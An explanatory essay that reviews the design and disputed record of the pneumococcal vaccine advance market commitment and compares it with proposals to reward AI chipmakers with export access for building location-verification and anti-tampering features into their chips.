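# Vaccine advance market commitments as a model for funding AI safety and security

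## How an advance market commitment works

An advance market commitment (AMC) is a binding promise to pay a set price or subsidy for a product that meets a stated standard. The buyer makes the promise before suppliers invest, so suppliers can count on a market when they decide whether to start a research programme or build a factory. The best-known example is a $1.5 billion fund for pneumococcal conjugate vaccine (PCV), which protects children against a leading cause of severe pneumonia. Six donors pledged the money in 2007, and Gavi, the international alliance that finances vaccines for poor countries, launched the scheme in 2009. The scheme's results remain in dispute, but policy analysts now propose similar promises for the safety and security of AI.

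The usual case for such schemes starts from public goods, such as scientific knowledge, which one person can use without leaving less for others and from which nobody can easily exclude people who have not paid. A dose of vaccine serves only one child, so it is not a public good, but part of its benefit is public because a vaccinated child is less likely to infect neighbours, who pay nothing for the protection. Buyers who count only their own benefit buy too little of goods with public benefits, and firms invest too little in supplying them.

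Governments and charities can fill the gap with push funding, which pays for work in advance through grants and research contracts. The funder has to choose among projects whose prospects the researchers know better than it does, and it loses its money if the work fails. Pull funding, which includes prizes and AMCs, pays for a result once someone delivers it. A prize rewards a product that passes a test, whereas an AMC pays for each unit that users take up. *“No Regrets” Purchasing in a pandemic* explains that an advance purchase agreement binds a buyer to one firm, while an AMC is an offer to potential suppliers as a group.

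The economists Michael Kremer and Rachel Glennerster proposed AMCs in their book *Strong Medicine* (2004) for vaccines against diseases such as malaria, whose victims live mostly in poor countries. A patent rewards an inventor by allowing a high price, but that price shuts out people who cannot pay it, and even a monopoly earns little where most people are poor. Kremer and Glennerster therefore separated the reward from the price. Donors would add a top-up to the payment for each early dose, and in return the firm would agree to cap its own price close to the cost of production. According to *Advance Market Commitments* (Kremer, Levin and Snyder, 2020), the top-up strengthens the incentive to invent, and the cap keeps the finished vaccine affordable. Kremer and Glennerster meant the scheme to supplement push funding, not replace it.

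### The hold-up problem

Poverty is only part of the reason firms stay away. A few agencies buy vaccines on behalf of many poor countries, and once a vaccine exists they have good reason to push its price down towards the cost of making one more dose. A firm that foresees this will invest less or not at all. Economists call this the hold-up problem.

The numbers in this example are invented. A plant costs $300 million to build and can make 100 million doses over its life, at a further $1 each. The buyer values each dose at $5, so the plant is worth building: it yields $500 million of benefit for $400 million of cost. But once the plant is built, the firm cannot get the $300 million back by closing it, and it gains from selling at any price above $1. If the buyer can force the price down to $2, the firm earns only $100 million above production costs, which does not cover the cost of the plant.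 Firms that expect this will not build the plant, and the buyer gets no vaccine.

Now suppose a donor has promised a top-up of $2.50 a dose. The margin rises to $3.50 a dose, or $350 million in all. That covers the cost of the plant with $50 million to spare, so the firm builds it. The buyer and donor together pay $4.50 for a dose worth $5.

If no special fund backs a buyer's promise to pay a fair price, the buyer gains by breaking that promise as soon as the firm finishes its plant, and the firm knows this.

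*Designing Advance Market Commitments for New Vaccines* (Kremer, Levin and Snyder, 2020; published in *Management Science* in 2022) turns this reasoning into a formal model. A donor acts for a poor country and bargains with the firm after the firm has invested, and the firm receives a share β of the gains from trade. If a dose costs *c* to produce and the capacity behind it costs κ, a single body that controlled both sides would add capacity until the value of the last dose fell to *c* + κ. A firm that expects to bargain stops sooner, when that value is still *c* + κ/β. In the illustration, the firm gets $1 of the $4 difference between a dose's value and its production cost, so β is one quarter and the firm treats $3 of capacity as if it cost $12. Capacity shrinks to nothing as β approaches 0 and rises to the level the single body would choose as β approaches 1.

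In the same model, donors have to commit the money irrevocably. If unspent money returns to the donor, each dollar of subsidy costs the donor a dollar when the two sides bargain, so the fund has no effect on investment. Even when the donor cannot take the money back, the two sides bargain over it, and the firm keeps only its share β. The illustration is therefore a favourable case, because it assumes the firm keeps the whole top-up.

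### Close and distant targets

Kremer and Glennerster had in mind a vaccine that nobody had yet developed. Economists call such a target technologically distant because it still needs substantial research, and they call a target that is nearly ready for market technologically close. Kremer and colleagues found that the best design for an advance market commitment differs sharply between the two.

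With a close target, firms have already paid for most of the research, and what remains is to persuade them to build enough capacity for poor countries. Even a large fund may fail to do this if a firm earns no more by building a bigger plant. With a distant target, the fund has to be larger because it must also cover research, but exactly how it pays out matters less, since a firm deciding whether to begin research looks at the total reward. When the firm later decides how large a plant to build, it looks at what each extra unit of capacity will bring in. A fund with badly designed payments can therefore lead firms to develop a new product but still leave it in short supply.

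Who holds private information also depends on how close a product is to market. Early on, researchers may know much better than the funder whether an idea is likely to work, but nobody knows what the product will cost to make. Near the market, the funder can learn from published trials whether a vaccine works, but the firm has learned its own production costs and has no reason to reveal them. Terms generous enough to attract a firm with high costs will then overpay a firm with low ones. Kremer, Levin and Snyder, who all sat on the expert group that advised on the pneumococcal fund, recall that the group could not narrow the range of plausible costs very far, even after interviews with industry and consultants. Because of this risk of overpaying near the market, a more distant target can, under some conditions, cost the funder less, although it requires more research.

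The largest difference is in the market test, the rule that the funder pays no subsidy unless users want the product enough to pay part of its price. A funder can inspect a product that is almost finished but cannot fully describe one that may be ten years away, so a firm might meet every written requirement with something few people want. The need may also disappear. Kremer and colleagues give the example of a malaria vaccine that arrives after genetic modification has wiped out the mosquitoes that carry the disease.

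In the formal model, a small copayment by the recipient country acts as a "kill switch" that blocks the purchase of a useless product. The donor cannot be trusted with this decision because, if the money sits in a locked fund, donor and firm can both gain by approving a useless product and splitting the proceeds. The country gets no share, so it refuses to pay even a few cents for something worthless. An infinitesimal copayment is enough in the model, but only because the bad product has no value at all. It would not stop a mediocre product, and a copayment large enough to do so might also deter countries from taking a good one.

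### The pneumococcal contract

The working group that developed the idea began with malaria and moved to pneumococcal disease. Snyder, Begor and Berndt, in *Economic Perspectives On The Advance Market Commitment For Pneumococcal Vaccines* (2011), give two reasons for the change. Pneumococcal disease killed more than 800,000 young children a year, and suitable vaccines were already in late-stage development, so results could come quickly.

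Gavi's *How the pneumococcal AMC works* lists the donors' pledges as $635 million from Italy, $485 million from the United Kingdom, $200 million from Canada, $80 million from Russia, and $50 million each from Norway and the Gates Foundation.

The donors signed grant agreements with the International Bank for Reconstruction and Development, the World Bank's main lending arm, rather than with vaccine makers. Under the offer agreement of June 2009, restated in Gavi's *Deed of Amendment and Restatement* (2011), the Bank had to pay up to $1.5 billion in top-ups as Gavi requested them. According to Gavi's *World Bank* page, the Bank had to provide the money even if donors paid late. English law governed the agreement, and any dispute that Gavi and the Bank could not settle would go to arbitration in The Hague.

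To qualify, a vaccine had to meet a target product profile, the World Health Organization's list of minimum requirements. An independent committee judged each application. It could relax the profile if no manufacturer could meet it in time but could never tighten it, so firms that had invested did not risk facing a stricter standard. Gavi and the Bank could jointly suspend payments if a vaccine lost its licence, if a firm became insolvent, or if they judged that the scheme was irreparably failing its objectives. If they found no remedy, they could cancel the commitment.

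A firm that joined signed a contract to supply at least 10 million doses a year for at least ten years, and had up to five years to build the capacity. It received $7 for each early dose, at least half of which was the top-up. The rest was the firm's own price, which could not exceed $3.50 at the outset, though the committee could raise the cap for inflation. When the firm had used up its share of the fund, the top-up stopped and the firm had to keep selling at its own price, now called the tail price, until the contract ended. Gavi paid most of that price, and the recipient country paid a copayment, which was $0.20 a dose for the poorest countries.

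The World Bank's guarantee covered only the top-up. Gavi had to pay the tail price from its own budget, and this funding was much less secure because Gavi's board had to approve the budget for each supply contract. Snyder and colleagues calculated that Gavi would spend $6.3 billion if firms supplied the full 200 million doses a year for ten years, about four times the better-known sum that the donors had promised.

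In March 2010 GlaxoSmithKline and Pfizer each agreed to supply 30 million doses a year. That was 15% of the 200 million doses Gavi expected to need each year, so each firm earned 15% of the fund, or $225 million. At $3.50 a dose, that money pays the top-up on about 64 million doses. Each firm supplies 300 million doses over ten years, so it receives only the tail price of $3.50 for the other 236 million or so. Its average revenue over the whole contract is $4.25 a dose. If a firm had offered a lower tail price, the top-up would have risen to keep the early price at $7, and its $225 million would have run out sooner.

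The firm had to be ready to deliver all 30 million doses each year, but Gavi did not have to order them. To share that risk, UNICEF, which bought the vaccine for Gavi, guaranteed to order 20% of the annual commitment in the first year, 15% in the second and 10% in the third. These guarantees covered 13.5 million of the contract's 300 million doses.

### Tying the fund to capacity

In the original design, a firm would have collected a subsidy on every dose until the fund was empty, whatever the size of its plant. The expert group recommended that donors tie each firm's share of the fund to the supply it promised. Gavi's *Advance Market Commitment for Pneumococcal Vaccines Implementation Working Group Report* (2008) put the rate at $75 million for every 10 million doses of yearly capacity.

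Under a plain subsidy of $3.50 a dose, a lone supplier making 30 million doses a year would receive $105 million annually. With no competitors for the money, it could collect the whole $1.5 billion in about 14 years. The table compares the two rules for a single supplier, ignoring interest.

| Doses supplied each year | Plain subsidy per dose | Share tied to capacity |
|---|---|---|
| 30 million | $1.5 billion over about 14 years | $225 million over about 2 years |
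| 60 million | $1.5 billion over about 7 years | $450 million over about 2 years |
| 200 million | $1.5 billion over about 2 years | $1.5 billion over about 2 years |

With the plain subsidy, a supplier that builds a larger plant receives the same money sooner. That advantage disappears if the unspent fund earns interest that eventually goes to the supplier, because the firm then loses nothing by waiting. Kremer and colleagues proved that in this case the subsidy adds nothing to a lone supplier's incentive to build capacity, so donors could spend the entire fund and get no more vaccine each year than they would have without it.

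Snyder and colleagues roughly estimated the difference with a simulation. A single profit-maximising firm supplied 200 million doses a year when its subsidy depended on its commitment, and 55 million under a plain subsidy without that condition. The net social benefit fell from $9.1 billion to $1.7 billion. With a plain subsidy, two competing firms supplied 187 million doses and three supplied the full 200 million. But in the formal model, a plain subsidy adds no capacity if interest stays in the fund, regardless of how many firms take part. The designers could not count on competition anyway, because they feared that only one manufacturer might have costs low enough to join.

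Tying the money to capacity can also deter a firm, because it must commit to a large plant before it knows how much countries will order. Snyder and colleagues simulated a case in which demand was equally likely to reach 200 million doses or to be zero. The firm facing the capacity rule refused to take part, while the firm with a plain subsidy still supplied 37 million doses a year. Adding UNICEF's modest purchase guarantees brought the first firm back, at the full 200 million.

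## What the pneumococcal commitment achieved

Poor countries took up pneumococcal vaccine much faster than other new vaccines. The scheme's designers and critics largely agree on that, but they disagree about how much of the speed came from the AMC and whether donors could have achieved the same result for less money.

### The comparison with rotavirus vaccine

The designers compare the pneumococcal vaccine with the vaccine against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea in small children. Gavi paid for both over roughly the same period, but only the pneumococcal vaccine had an AMC. For each vaccine, Kremer and colleagues divided the share of children who had received the full course in the 73 AMC-eligible countries by the share worldwide. On this measure, these countries caught up with global coverage almost five years faster for the pneumococcal vaccine than for the rotavirus vaccine.

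They chose rotavirus by elimination from six global vaccine programmes. Three of the others involved older vaccines. Many rich countries do not use yellow fever vaccine, so it has no useful worldwide rate. The vaccine against human papillomavirus (HPV), which causes cervical cancer, goes to older children, who are harder to reach than infants.

To convert the gap into a number of children, they multiplied the difference between the two ratios in each year by world pneumococcal vaccine coverage and the number of infants in Gavi countries. To use invented figures, if the ratios in one year were 0.9 and 0.4, world coverage was 40%, and Gavi countries had 80 million infants, then 16 million fewer infants would have been vaccinated at the slower pace. With the real figures, the total from the second to the tenth year after the vaccine's introduction was 67 million.

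Each child needs three doses. Kremer and colleagues calculated from an earlier cost-effectiveness study that a dose saves about 0.063 disability-adjusted life years (years of healthy life lost to illness or early death). Vaccinating 67 million children therefore saves 67 million × 3 × 0.063, or a little over 12 million, healthy years.

Kremer and colleagues, who helped design the AMC, write that they "lack a valid counterfactual" because nobody knows whether or when firms would have developed the vaccines without it, what prices they would have charged, or how much push funding donors would have provided instead. They argue instead that the vaccine was so cost-effective, at about $83 per healthy year gained at the initial prices, that even a small chance that the AMC sped up its arrival would have justified the scheme.

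Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, attributes most of the rotavirus vaccine's delay to the recall of the first vaccine and to early trials of its successors in the wrong regions, with manufacturers at first testing only in Europe and the Americas. A vaccine without those setbacks might have spread faster than the rotavirus vaccine did, even without an AMC.

The Unjournal, which publishes open evaluations of research, asked three reviewers to assess the paper. They were generally positive but had doubts about the estimate. Joel Tan tried other vaccines in place of rotavirus and found that their coverage had grown even more slowly, so the choice of rotavirus had not exaggerated the AMC's effect. According to an unsigned spreadsheet, *Counterfactual Impact of the Pneumococcal Vaccine Advanced Market Commitment*, coverage in Gavi countries over 12 years averaged 49% for pneumococcal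 vaccine, 12% for rotavirus, 9% for yellow fever and 2% for HPV. Replacing rotavirus with a weighted mix of the three comparison vaccines barely changes the estimated effect. But this tests only the choice of comparison vaccine, and the estimate still counts everything else that made pneumococcal vaccine spread quickly as an effect of the AMC.

Tan also suspected that the figure for healthy years was too high overall, because it relied on an old estimate of the disease's toll, which had been falling in poor countries for two decades before the AMC. Another reviewer, Dan Tortorice, wanted the benefit estimated against different counterfactuals. The designers agreed that readers should treat the number cautiously, but replied that it left out any benefit from earlier development of the vaccine. Both of Gavi's evaluations of the scheme's results looked for that benefit and did not find it.

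### The case against the scheme

The best-known critic is the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF). Its *Analysis and Critique of the Advance Market Commitment (AMC)* (2020) objects first to the choice of disease. A pneumococcal vaccine had been on the market since 2000, and MSF argues that poor countries went without it because of its price, not because research was lacking. This slightly oversimplifies the problem, because that vaccine covered the strains common in rich countries. But MSF is right that little remained to invent, since suitable vaccines were already in late-stage trials.

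MSF also objected to where the money went. Pfizer and GlaxoSmithKline (GSK) received $1.238 billion, or 82% of the fund. The Serum Institute of India, the first manufacturer from a developing country to qualify, won $75 million, or 5%, in 2020. Its executive director, who had attended almost every meeting about the AMC, recalled predicting that big drug companies would take most of the money, with "maybe a few crumbs left for us".

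The manufacturers also did not disclose their costs. According to MSF, the design team had neither the data nor enough expertise to negotiate well, and a price cap below $3.50 might still have attracted both firms. Over the following decade, the firms cut their prices by only about 15%.

Between 2012 and 2014, supply fell short by up to 29 million doses, which delayed the vaccine's introduction in 23 countries. MSF estimates that 26 million children were born without access to it as a result. MSF still credits the AMC with increasing manufacturers' capacity and making the vaccine more available.

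MSF blames the shortages on cautious firms and on contracts based on low forecasts. Boston Consulting Group's *The Advance Market Commitment Pilot for Pneumococcal Vaccines* (2015), the first of the two evaluations of results, found that UNICEF's ordering also contributed. In the first three rounds of contracts, UNICEF deliberately ordered less than the forecast demand to leave part of the fund for a third manufacturer, so Pfizer and GSK expanded less aggressively than they might have. This complicates MSF's argument for holding back more of the money for new suppliers, because doing so reduced supply in the early years and the new supplier did not arrive until 2020.

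### Supply, uptake and research

The consultancy Dalberg carried out the second evaluation, Gavi's *Mécanisme pilote de garantie de marché du vaccin conjugué contre le pneumocoque* (2021). Dalberg interviewed 71 people, reviewed more than 80 documents and compared the pneumococcal vaccine with three others that Gavi financed without an AMC: rotavirus, HPV and Hib, a vaccine against another bacterium that causes pneumonia and meningitis. Gavi commissioned the work, and many of the people interviewed had helped to run the scheme. The evaluators invited MSF five times to contribute and got no answer.

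The evidence is strongest on supply, the only area where the evaluators gave their conclusions the top rating for strength. Deliveries to Gavi countries rose from 3 million doses in 2010 to about 150 million a year by 2016. GSK reported spending $400 million on extra capacity and Pfizer more than $100 million. Both had planned some of this expansion before the launch, so it is unclear how much of it the AMC caused. The AMC may have influenced even those earlier plans, since it had been in design for years and Pfizer knew when making its plans that one was probably coming. GSK told the evaluators that the scheme had given it the confidence to invest, but GSK also received $540 million from the fund and so has a reason to speak well of it.

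Supply was still unreliable at first. In 2013, production problems at GSK cut deliveries by 14 million doses, and Bangladesh and Nigeria each waited more than a year. The manufacturers complained that Gavi and UNICEF forecast too much demand, too soon. Planned doses exceeded shipments in every year but 2011. Because shipments are a poor measure of demand when the vaccine is scarce, this does not necessarily contradict MSF. Later in the decade, when supply had largely caught up, firms were left storing doses that countries had not yet ordered, and both came to rely on their own forecasts. The firms had good reason to care whether the forecasts were right, since UNICEF guaranteed to buy only a small part of each contract.

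Uptake was fast too. More than half of the 73 countries introduced the vaccine within four years, compared with seven years for Hib and eight for rotavirus. The lead is smaller when measured by children reached instead of countries. The pneumococcal vaccine took 11 years to reach half of the children born in these countries, and the Hib vaccine took about 13.

The evaluators estimated how many lives the faster rollout saved, using a model that predicts the number of deaths at a given level of vaccine coverage. With the pneumococcal vaccine's actual coverage, they estimated that it saved 752,000 lives over 11 years. If coverage had grown only as fast as it did for the Hib vaccine, the estimate fell to 346,000, and at the rotavirus vaccine's rate it fell to 288,000. By these estimates, the faster rollout saved between 406,000 and 464,000 additional lives.

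It is much less clear how many of those are due to the AMC. Gavi's evaluators call the comparison very imperfect and say that it does not separate the AMC's effect from that of the rest of Gavi's pneumococcal programme. Gavi had already decided to offer the vaccine in 2006, before donors made their pledge. According to Boston Consulting Group, by early 2015 Gavi had spent $851 million from the AMC fund on the vaccine and $1.18 billion from other sources.

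Most country officials did not know that the AMC existed. Evaluators who looked closely at seven countries found that governments had acted because the disease killed many children, the vaccine was available and Gavi encouraged them to. Predictable long-term prices, which the AMC's designers had expected to persuade governments, hardly came up. Price did matter to some countries that no longer received Gavi's help. Indonesia had been paying almost $20 a dose, and the chance to buy at $2.90 was essential to its decision to vaccinate nationwide.

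The AMC's best claim to have sped up uptake is that it made the vaccine more available by helping to pay for production capacity. But the rotavirus shortage complicates the comparison. Some countries asked for both vaccines and took the pneumococcal one because no rotavirus vaccine was available. The shortage therefore widened the gap between the two by slowing rotavirus uptake and speeding up pneumococcal uptake. Kremer and colleagues see the worse rotavirus shortage as a sign that firms expand capacity faster when an AMC pays them to. That may be right, but a recall and badly placed trials could have produced much the same pattern.

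The AMC did little to speed up research. The five manufacturers that the evaluators interviewed said it had not noticeably accelerated their work on new pneumococcal vaccines. Serum's vaccine arrived five years later than planned, after eight or nine years of clinical trials and difficulties with regulators. Serum also had a grant from the Gates Foundation, so its vaccine does not show what pull funding can do alone. The exception was packaging. Pfizer and GSK both developed four-dose vials, which are cheaper and take up less refrigerated space, and one of the companies said it would probably not have done so without the AMC.

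Gavi's English summary of the evaluation calls the scheme "relatively ineffective at driving price competition". One reason was that a third supplier arrived late. Another was that a firm could not increase its share of the fund by cutting its price. By the end of 2020 Pfizer was charging $2.90 a dose and GSK $3.05, both for multi-dose vials. Serum entered at $2.00, and by August 2021 Kenya and Kyrgyzstan had applied to switch to its vaccine.

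By then 60 of the 73 countries had introduced a pneumococcal vaccine. India, which has the most children of any country in the scheme, had started late and in only five states. It announced a nationwide rollout in 2021. Pneumococcal disease still kills many people. Pneumonia from all causes killed 610,000 children under five in 2023, according to Stop Pneumonia's *SECURE PCV* (2026), and the pneumococcal bacterium accounts for about a quarter of pneumonia deaths across all ages.

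### Did donors pay too much?

In a statement on Serum's award, MSF (2020) cited an independent evaluation that found Gavi had probably paid Pfizer and GSK more than necessary, partly because it did not know their costs. The vaccine was taking up roughly 40% of Gavi's vaccine budget. Kremer and colleagues compare Gavi's price with the at least $12 a dose paid by lower-income countries in the Americas and the $137 paid by the US government's disease-control agency. These comparisons don't show whether Gavi overpaid, because a price can be far below what other buyers pay and still be more than a firm needed to take part.

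The designers accept that at least one firm would probably have joined for less, since both firms stayed in when the price fell to $2.90. They argue that donors could not have known this in advance, and that offering too little would have been a much worse mistake than offering too much. A firm's minimum price may also be well above its manufacturing cost, because the firm has to recover the cost of its plant and may fear that richer countries will demand the same discount.

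One worked example compares a price of $3.50 a dose with a price of $2. The lower price saves donors $1,500 on every 1,000 doses, which they can spend on other health programmes. But if firms refuse to supply at $2, children lose the 63 healthy years that 1,000 doses would have saved. Donors would then keep the $3,550 those doses would have cost them, made up of $2,000 for the vaccine, $750 in average top-ups and $1,000 for delivery, less $200 in copayments from the countries.

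Whether the lower price is worth the risk depends on how cheaply the money could save healthy years elsewhere. If *h* is the number of healthy years that a dollar buys in other programmes, the lower price is better only when the risk of refusal is below

1.50*h* / (0.063 − 3.55*h*).

| Cost of a healthy year elsewhere | Healthy years bought with the savings, per 1,000 doses | Net healthy years lost if firms refuse, per 1,000 doses | Highest risk of refusal worth taking |
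|---|---|---|---|
| $1,638 | 0.9 | 60.8 | 1.5% |
| $500 | 3.0 | 55.9 | 5.4% |
| $150 | 10.0 | 39.3 | 25.4% |

Average income per person in Gavi countries was $1,638 in 2009, which was the limit for a highly cost-effective programme under the World Health Organization's standard. If the alternative cost that much, donors should have offered $2 only if they were more than 98% sure that firms would accept. If it cost $150, they could have taken a one-in-four risk that firms would refuse.

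The result therefore depends heavily on what else the savings could have bought, and $1,638 per healthy year seems a generous assumption for an organisation that buys vaccines. If Gavi could have bought healthy years at $83 each, the estimated cost for the pneumococcal vaccine itself, the same formula gives a break-even risk of about 89%. Few programmes may be that cheap, but the strong version of the designers' defence holds only if the alternatives are much worse value than the vaccine.

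The calculation also assumes that a refusal is final. In practice donors might have gone back with a better offer, so starting low would have delayed the programme, perhaps causing deaths, but not ended it. The calculation also takes the donors' ignorance of costs as given. MSF objects to this and wants manufacturers to disclose their costs before donors agree a price. The designers show that a careful buyer who lacks this information should offer more than the expected cost, but not that $3.50 was the right amount or that donors could not have learned more before they signed.

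The same method suggests that the copayment of $0.20 was too high for the countries. Even if other programmes could save a healthy year of life for $150, abolishing the copayment would have been worthwhile if it had increased the number of children vaccinated by 4.8%. Full participation by India would have increased that number by about 53%, so a 9% chance of bringing India in would have been enough to justify abolishing it. Nobody knows whether the copayment kept India out. Interviews in Gavi's second evaluation suggest that price was not the main consideration for many governments.

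### How advocates retell the record

Advocates of new AMCs often simplify what the pneumococcal commitment achieved. *How to start an advance market commitment (AMC)*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, says that the commitment "accelerated vaccine development and distribution by around 5 years" and saved an estimated 700,000 lives. Both numbers resemble figures in the paper by Kremer and colleagues, but the paper's figures measure something different.

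The paper's total of 700,000 lives counts every child the vaccine saved, including those who would have received it without an AMC. The second evaluation's total of 752,000 also includes such children, and more than a third of those lives would have been saved even at the rotavirus vaccine's slower pace. The five years are the difference in how quickly coverage in Gavi countries caught up with global coverage. The paper doesn't estimate how much sooner anyone developed a vaccine.

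Boston Consulting Group found that Pfizer's and GSK's vaccines became available in line with the schedules the companies had before the AMC. It concluded that the AMC had "very little influence" on research, but also that it was "not a true test" of whether an AMC can stimulate early-stage research. The pneumococcal record is therefore reasonable evidence that an AMC can help expand the supply of an existing product, but almost no evidence about whether one can help create a product that nobody has yet invented.

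## Export access as payment for secure chips

A government can also reward firms for developing a product by permitting them to sell it. The United States restricts exports of the specialised chips that developers use to train and run large AI models, and the restrictions cost American designers such as Nvidia substantial revenue. *Secure, Governable Chips*, a January 2024 paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, proposed using the chance to recover that revenue as an incentive. It recommended that the Commerce Department make "advance export market commitments", promises of future export access to firms that build specified security features into their chips.

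The main feature is a security module, which would stop a chip from running unless its built-in software was genuine and up to date. The module could also require an operating licence, a digital key that the manufacturer or a regulator renews periodically, so that a smuggled chip would eventually stop working. A trusted execution environment, a sealed region of the processor, would let a company prove how much computation it had used to train a model without sharing its code or data.

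Many chips already contain parts of this design. Apple uses similar hardware to keep unauthorised apps off the iPhone, and Google uses it to check remotely that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centres. But these commercial versions would not usually withstand a well-funded attacker with physical access to the chip. CNAS estimated that leading firms could develop versions that would in 18 months to four years. The hardest part would be building hardware that prevents or reveals tampering.

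In return, Commerce could promise not to extend controls to new countries. For lower-risk customers in China, it could relax its "presumption of denial", the policy of normally refusing licences. Or it could replace country-wide restrictions with rules aimed at particular users and uses.

The scheme needs no public money because the chip firms' customers supply the reward. But a government that relaxes a control gives up whatever security the control provided. A promise not to extend controls gives up less security, but it is a weaker reward because firms cannot know whether the government would have extended them without the promise.

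In a footnote, CNAS supports the analogy by saying that AMCs "have seen success in incentivizing the development of new vaccines". The pneumococcal AMC is poor evidence for this because it did little to speed up research. Its record gives some reason to think that a promised market could get an existing location check adopted quickly, but almost no reason to think that it could lead to the development of a tamper-proof chip.

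### From relief to conditional controls

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, had already raised the possibility of exempting safer chips. When it tightened its rules in October 2023, it asked for proposals for hardware that could limit the training of large models with dangerous capabilities. CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (December 2024), a primer for policymakers, built on this request. It left out the name of the vaccine analogy and called for "conditional export licensing", under which Commerce would exempt chips with approved features from new restrictions.

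For example, Commerce could continue to approve most exports to Vietnam and the United Arab Emirates if the chips had secure location verification, and refuse most exports of chips without it. To verify a location, a server at a known place sends the chip a short message and times the reply. Light covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond and no signal travels faster, so if the reply arrives within 4 milliseconds, the chip is at most 600 kilometres away. A chip that close to a server in Singapore cannot be in China. An owner can delay the reply to make a chip seem farther away, but cannot make it seem nearer unless another machine answers with the chip's secret key. CNAS cites an estimate that a software version would cost less than $1 million to develop.

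Tao Burga, a co-author of the primer, turned the idea into draft regulations in 2025 at the Institute for Progress (IFP), another Washington think tank. His plan, rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, would amend a January 2025 rule that restricted AI chip exports to all but 18 countries. The rule let each firm in a partly restricted country import up to 1,700 chips a year without a licence, with no limit for the country as a whole. It counted chips in units of Nvidia's H100, so a chip with twice the processing performance used twice as much of the allowance.

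Burga expected smugglers to exploit this allowance through shell companies. He proposed cutting it to 200 chips in less trusted destinations, including India, Indonesia, Malaysia, the Philippines, Singapore and Thailand. Importers there could still buy up to 1,700 if the additional chips had a "High Security" certificate from BIS. To get a certificate, a manufacturer would have to show that officials could keep verifying that the chip had not moved to a prohibited country, or that the chip would become much less useful for prohibited purposes. In either case, tampering would have to be costly. BIS would accept applications based on location checks after 60 days, and after ten months it would also accept those based on limiting a chip's usefulness.

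Burga values 1,700 chips at $42.5 million, or $25,000 each. At that price, certification would allow an extra 1,500 chips, worth $37.5 million in sales, to be sold each year to each importer that wanted the full allowance. These sales count as a reward only if the importer could not have obtained a licence for ordinary chips. Even if the manufacturer kept only a tenth of that as profit, one such importer would cover a $1 million location check nearly four times over within a year. If tamper-proof hardware cost $500 million to develop, the manufacturer would need about 133 importers buying the full allowance for a year to recover the cost at that margin.

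The lower cap would do less against smuggling than it appears to. A smuggler would need nine shell companies instead of one to buy 1,700 ordinary chips, but Burga himself says a shell company can cost as little as a few thousand dollars, which is small compared with $42.5 million of chips. Nine sets of orders would, however, give investigators more to notice.

In its January 2024 report, CNAS proposed giving firms relief from existing or expected controls. Burga would instead tighten the rule for ordinary chips and let certified chips keep their current access. This is safer for the government, because exports would be no freer than before the plan even if someone defeated the security features. But firms would gain nothing over their current position, so they would have good reason to oppose the plan before it took effect. Burga also rules out using security features to justify exports to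 China or Russia, where he thinks a determined state might circumvent them.

His main precedent is the "encryption carve-out" of 2016, in which BIS exempted sensitive data from normal export restrictions if companies protected it with sufficiently strong encryption. All the major American cloud providers now offer services that meet the standard, and the government later added a similar exemption to its arms-export rules. The carve-out is good evidence that companies will adopt a security measure to gain easier access to foreign markets, but weaker evidence that they will invent one, because strong encryption already existed.

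### Comparison with an advance market commitment

| | Pneumococcal AMC | CNAS plan, January 2024 | IFP plan, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | A top-up on each early dose | Looser export controls | Exemption from a tighter cap |
| Who makes the promise | The World Bank, by contract | The Commerce Department | BIS, by regulation |
| Who sets or judges the standard | The World Health Organization sets it and an independent committee applies it | Commerce, working with intelligence and homeland security officials | BIS and partner agencies |
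| If policy changes | The World Bank still owes the money | A later administration can change the controls | BIS can change the cap or revoke a certificate |

Under both chip plans, a firm earns nothing until customers buy, but this market test protects the funder much less than it does with vaccines. Customers want computing power, while the security features mainly benefit the US government, and a smuggler would prefer safeguards that are easy to defeat. Certification alone therefore has to show that the features work.

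BIS would struggle to write a detailed standard for technology that does not yet exist. Burga proposes that BIS instead state broad security goals and judge each chip model on evidence from the manufacturer, such as attempts by independent experts to break the safeguards. This also suits an agency with too few staff to do all the testing itself. But a firm would have to invest before it knew whether its design would pass, and BIS could later revoke the certificate if it found the design no longer met the requirements. The pneumococcal contract, by contrast, let the committee relax the standard but never tighten it. Burga would allow a fixed technical test for well-understood features such as location checks, which would make the reward for those features more predictable.

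Discretion also leaves room for political pressure. According to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*, three people with knowledge of the matter said that the official in charge of BIS had pressed staff to speed up the H200 approvals. If that is right, a manufacturer might do better to lobby for export access than to spend years developing secure chips to earn it.

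The hold-up problem takes a new form here. Once a firm has built the features, the government can withdraw export access and still keep the security benefit. It can also loosen the export rules for everyone, so competitors who built nothing get the same access.

Suppose, for illustration, that a feature takes two years and $200 million to develop, then brings in $100 million of extra profit a year for four years. With a binding promise, the firm earns $400 million. Now suppose there is a 25% chance each year that a policy change permanently ends the reward, and the firm collects each year's profit only if the policy survives to the end of that year. The firm's expected earnings fall to about $115 million, so it does not invest. If development takes four years, they fall to about $65 million. With two years of development, the project breaks even at an annual risk of about one in seven.

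Congress could reduce the risk by writing the reward into law, which is harder to change than a regulation. CNAS also argues that firms that start early will have an advantage if the government later requires the features. That advantage could persuade a firm to begin work even if it doubts the promise of access, but much of its motive would then be the threat of regulation.

### Tampering and distrust

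Critics of on-chip controls doubt that the features would withstand tampering by hostile users. The CNAS primer acknowledges that the protections on Nvidia's H100 cannot stop an attacker with physical access, and recommends government funding for stronger hardware alongside the export incentive. It also argues that imperfect protection would still deter many smugglers if tampering were expensive or likely to destroy the chip.

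Burga considers two ways to evade location checks. An owner can easily disconnect the chip, but the missing replies would alert BIS. An attacker can also extract the chip's secret key and have another machine answer in its place. He thinks this would be very difficult across thousands of chips and perhaps feasible only for a state. His argument is convincing if the aim is to learn where smuggling happens, but less so if the aim is to deny China computing power. Alerting BIS does not recover the chips, and China is the kind of state-backed attacker he thinks might be able to extract the keys.

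Buyers may also distrust chips that a foreign government can monitor or control. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back doors in the H20, a less powerful chip made for the Chinese market, and cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors. The suspicion has an American precedent in the Clipper chip, which the US National Security Agency developed with a back door that gave officials access to private data.

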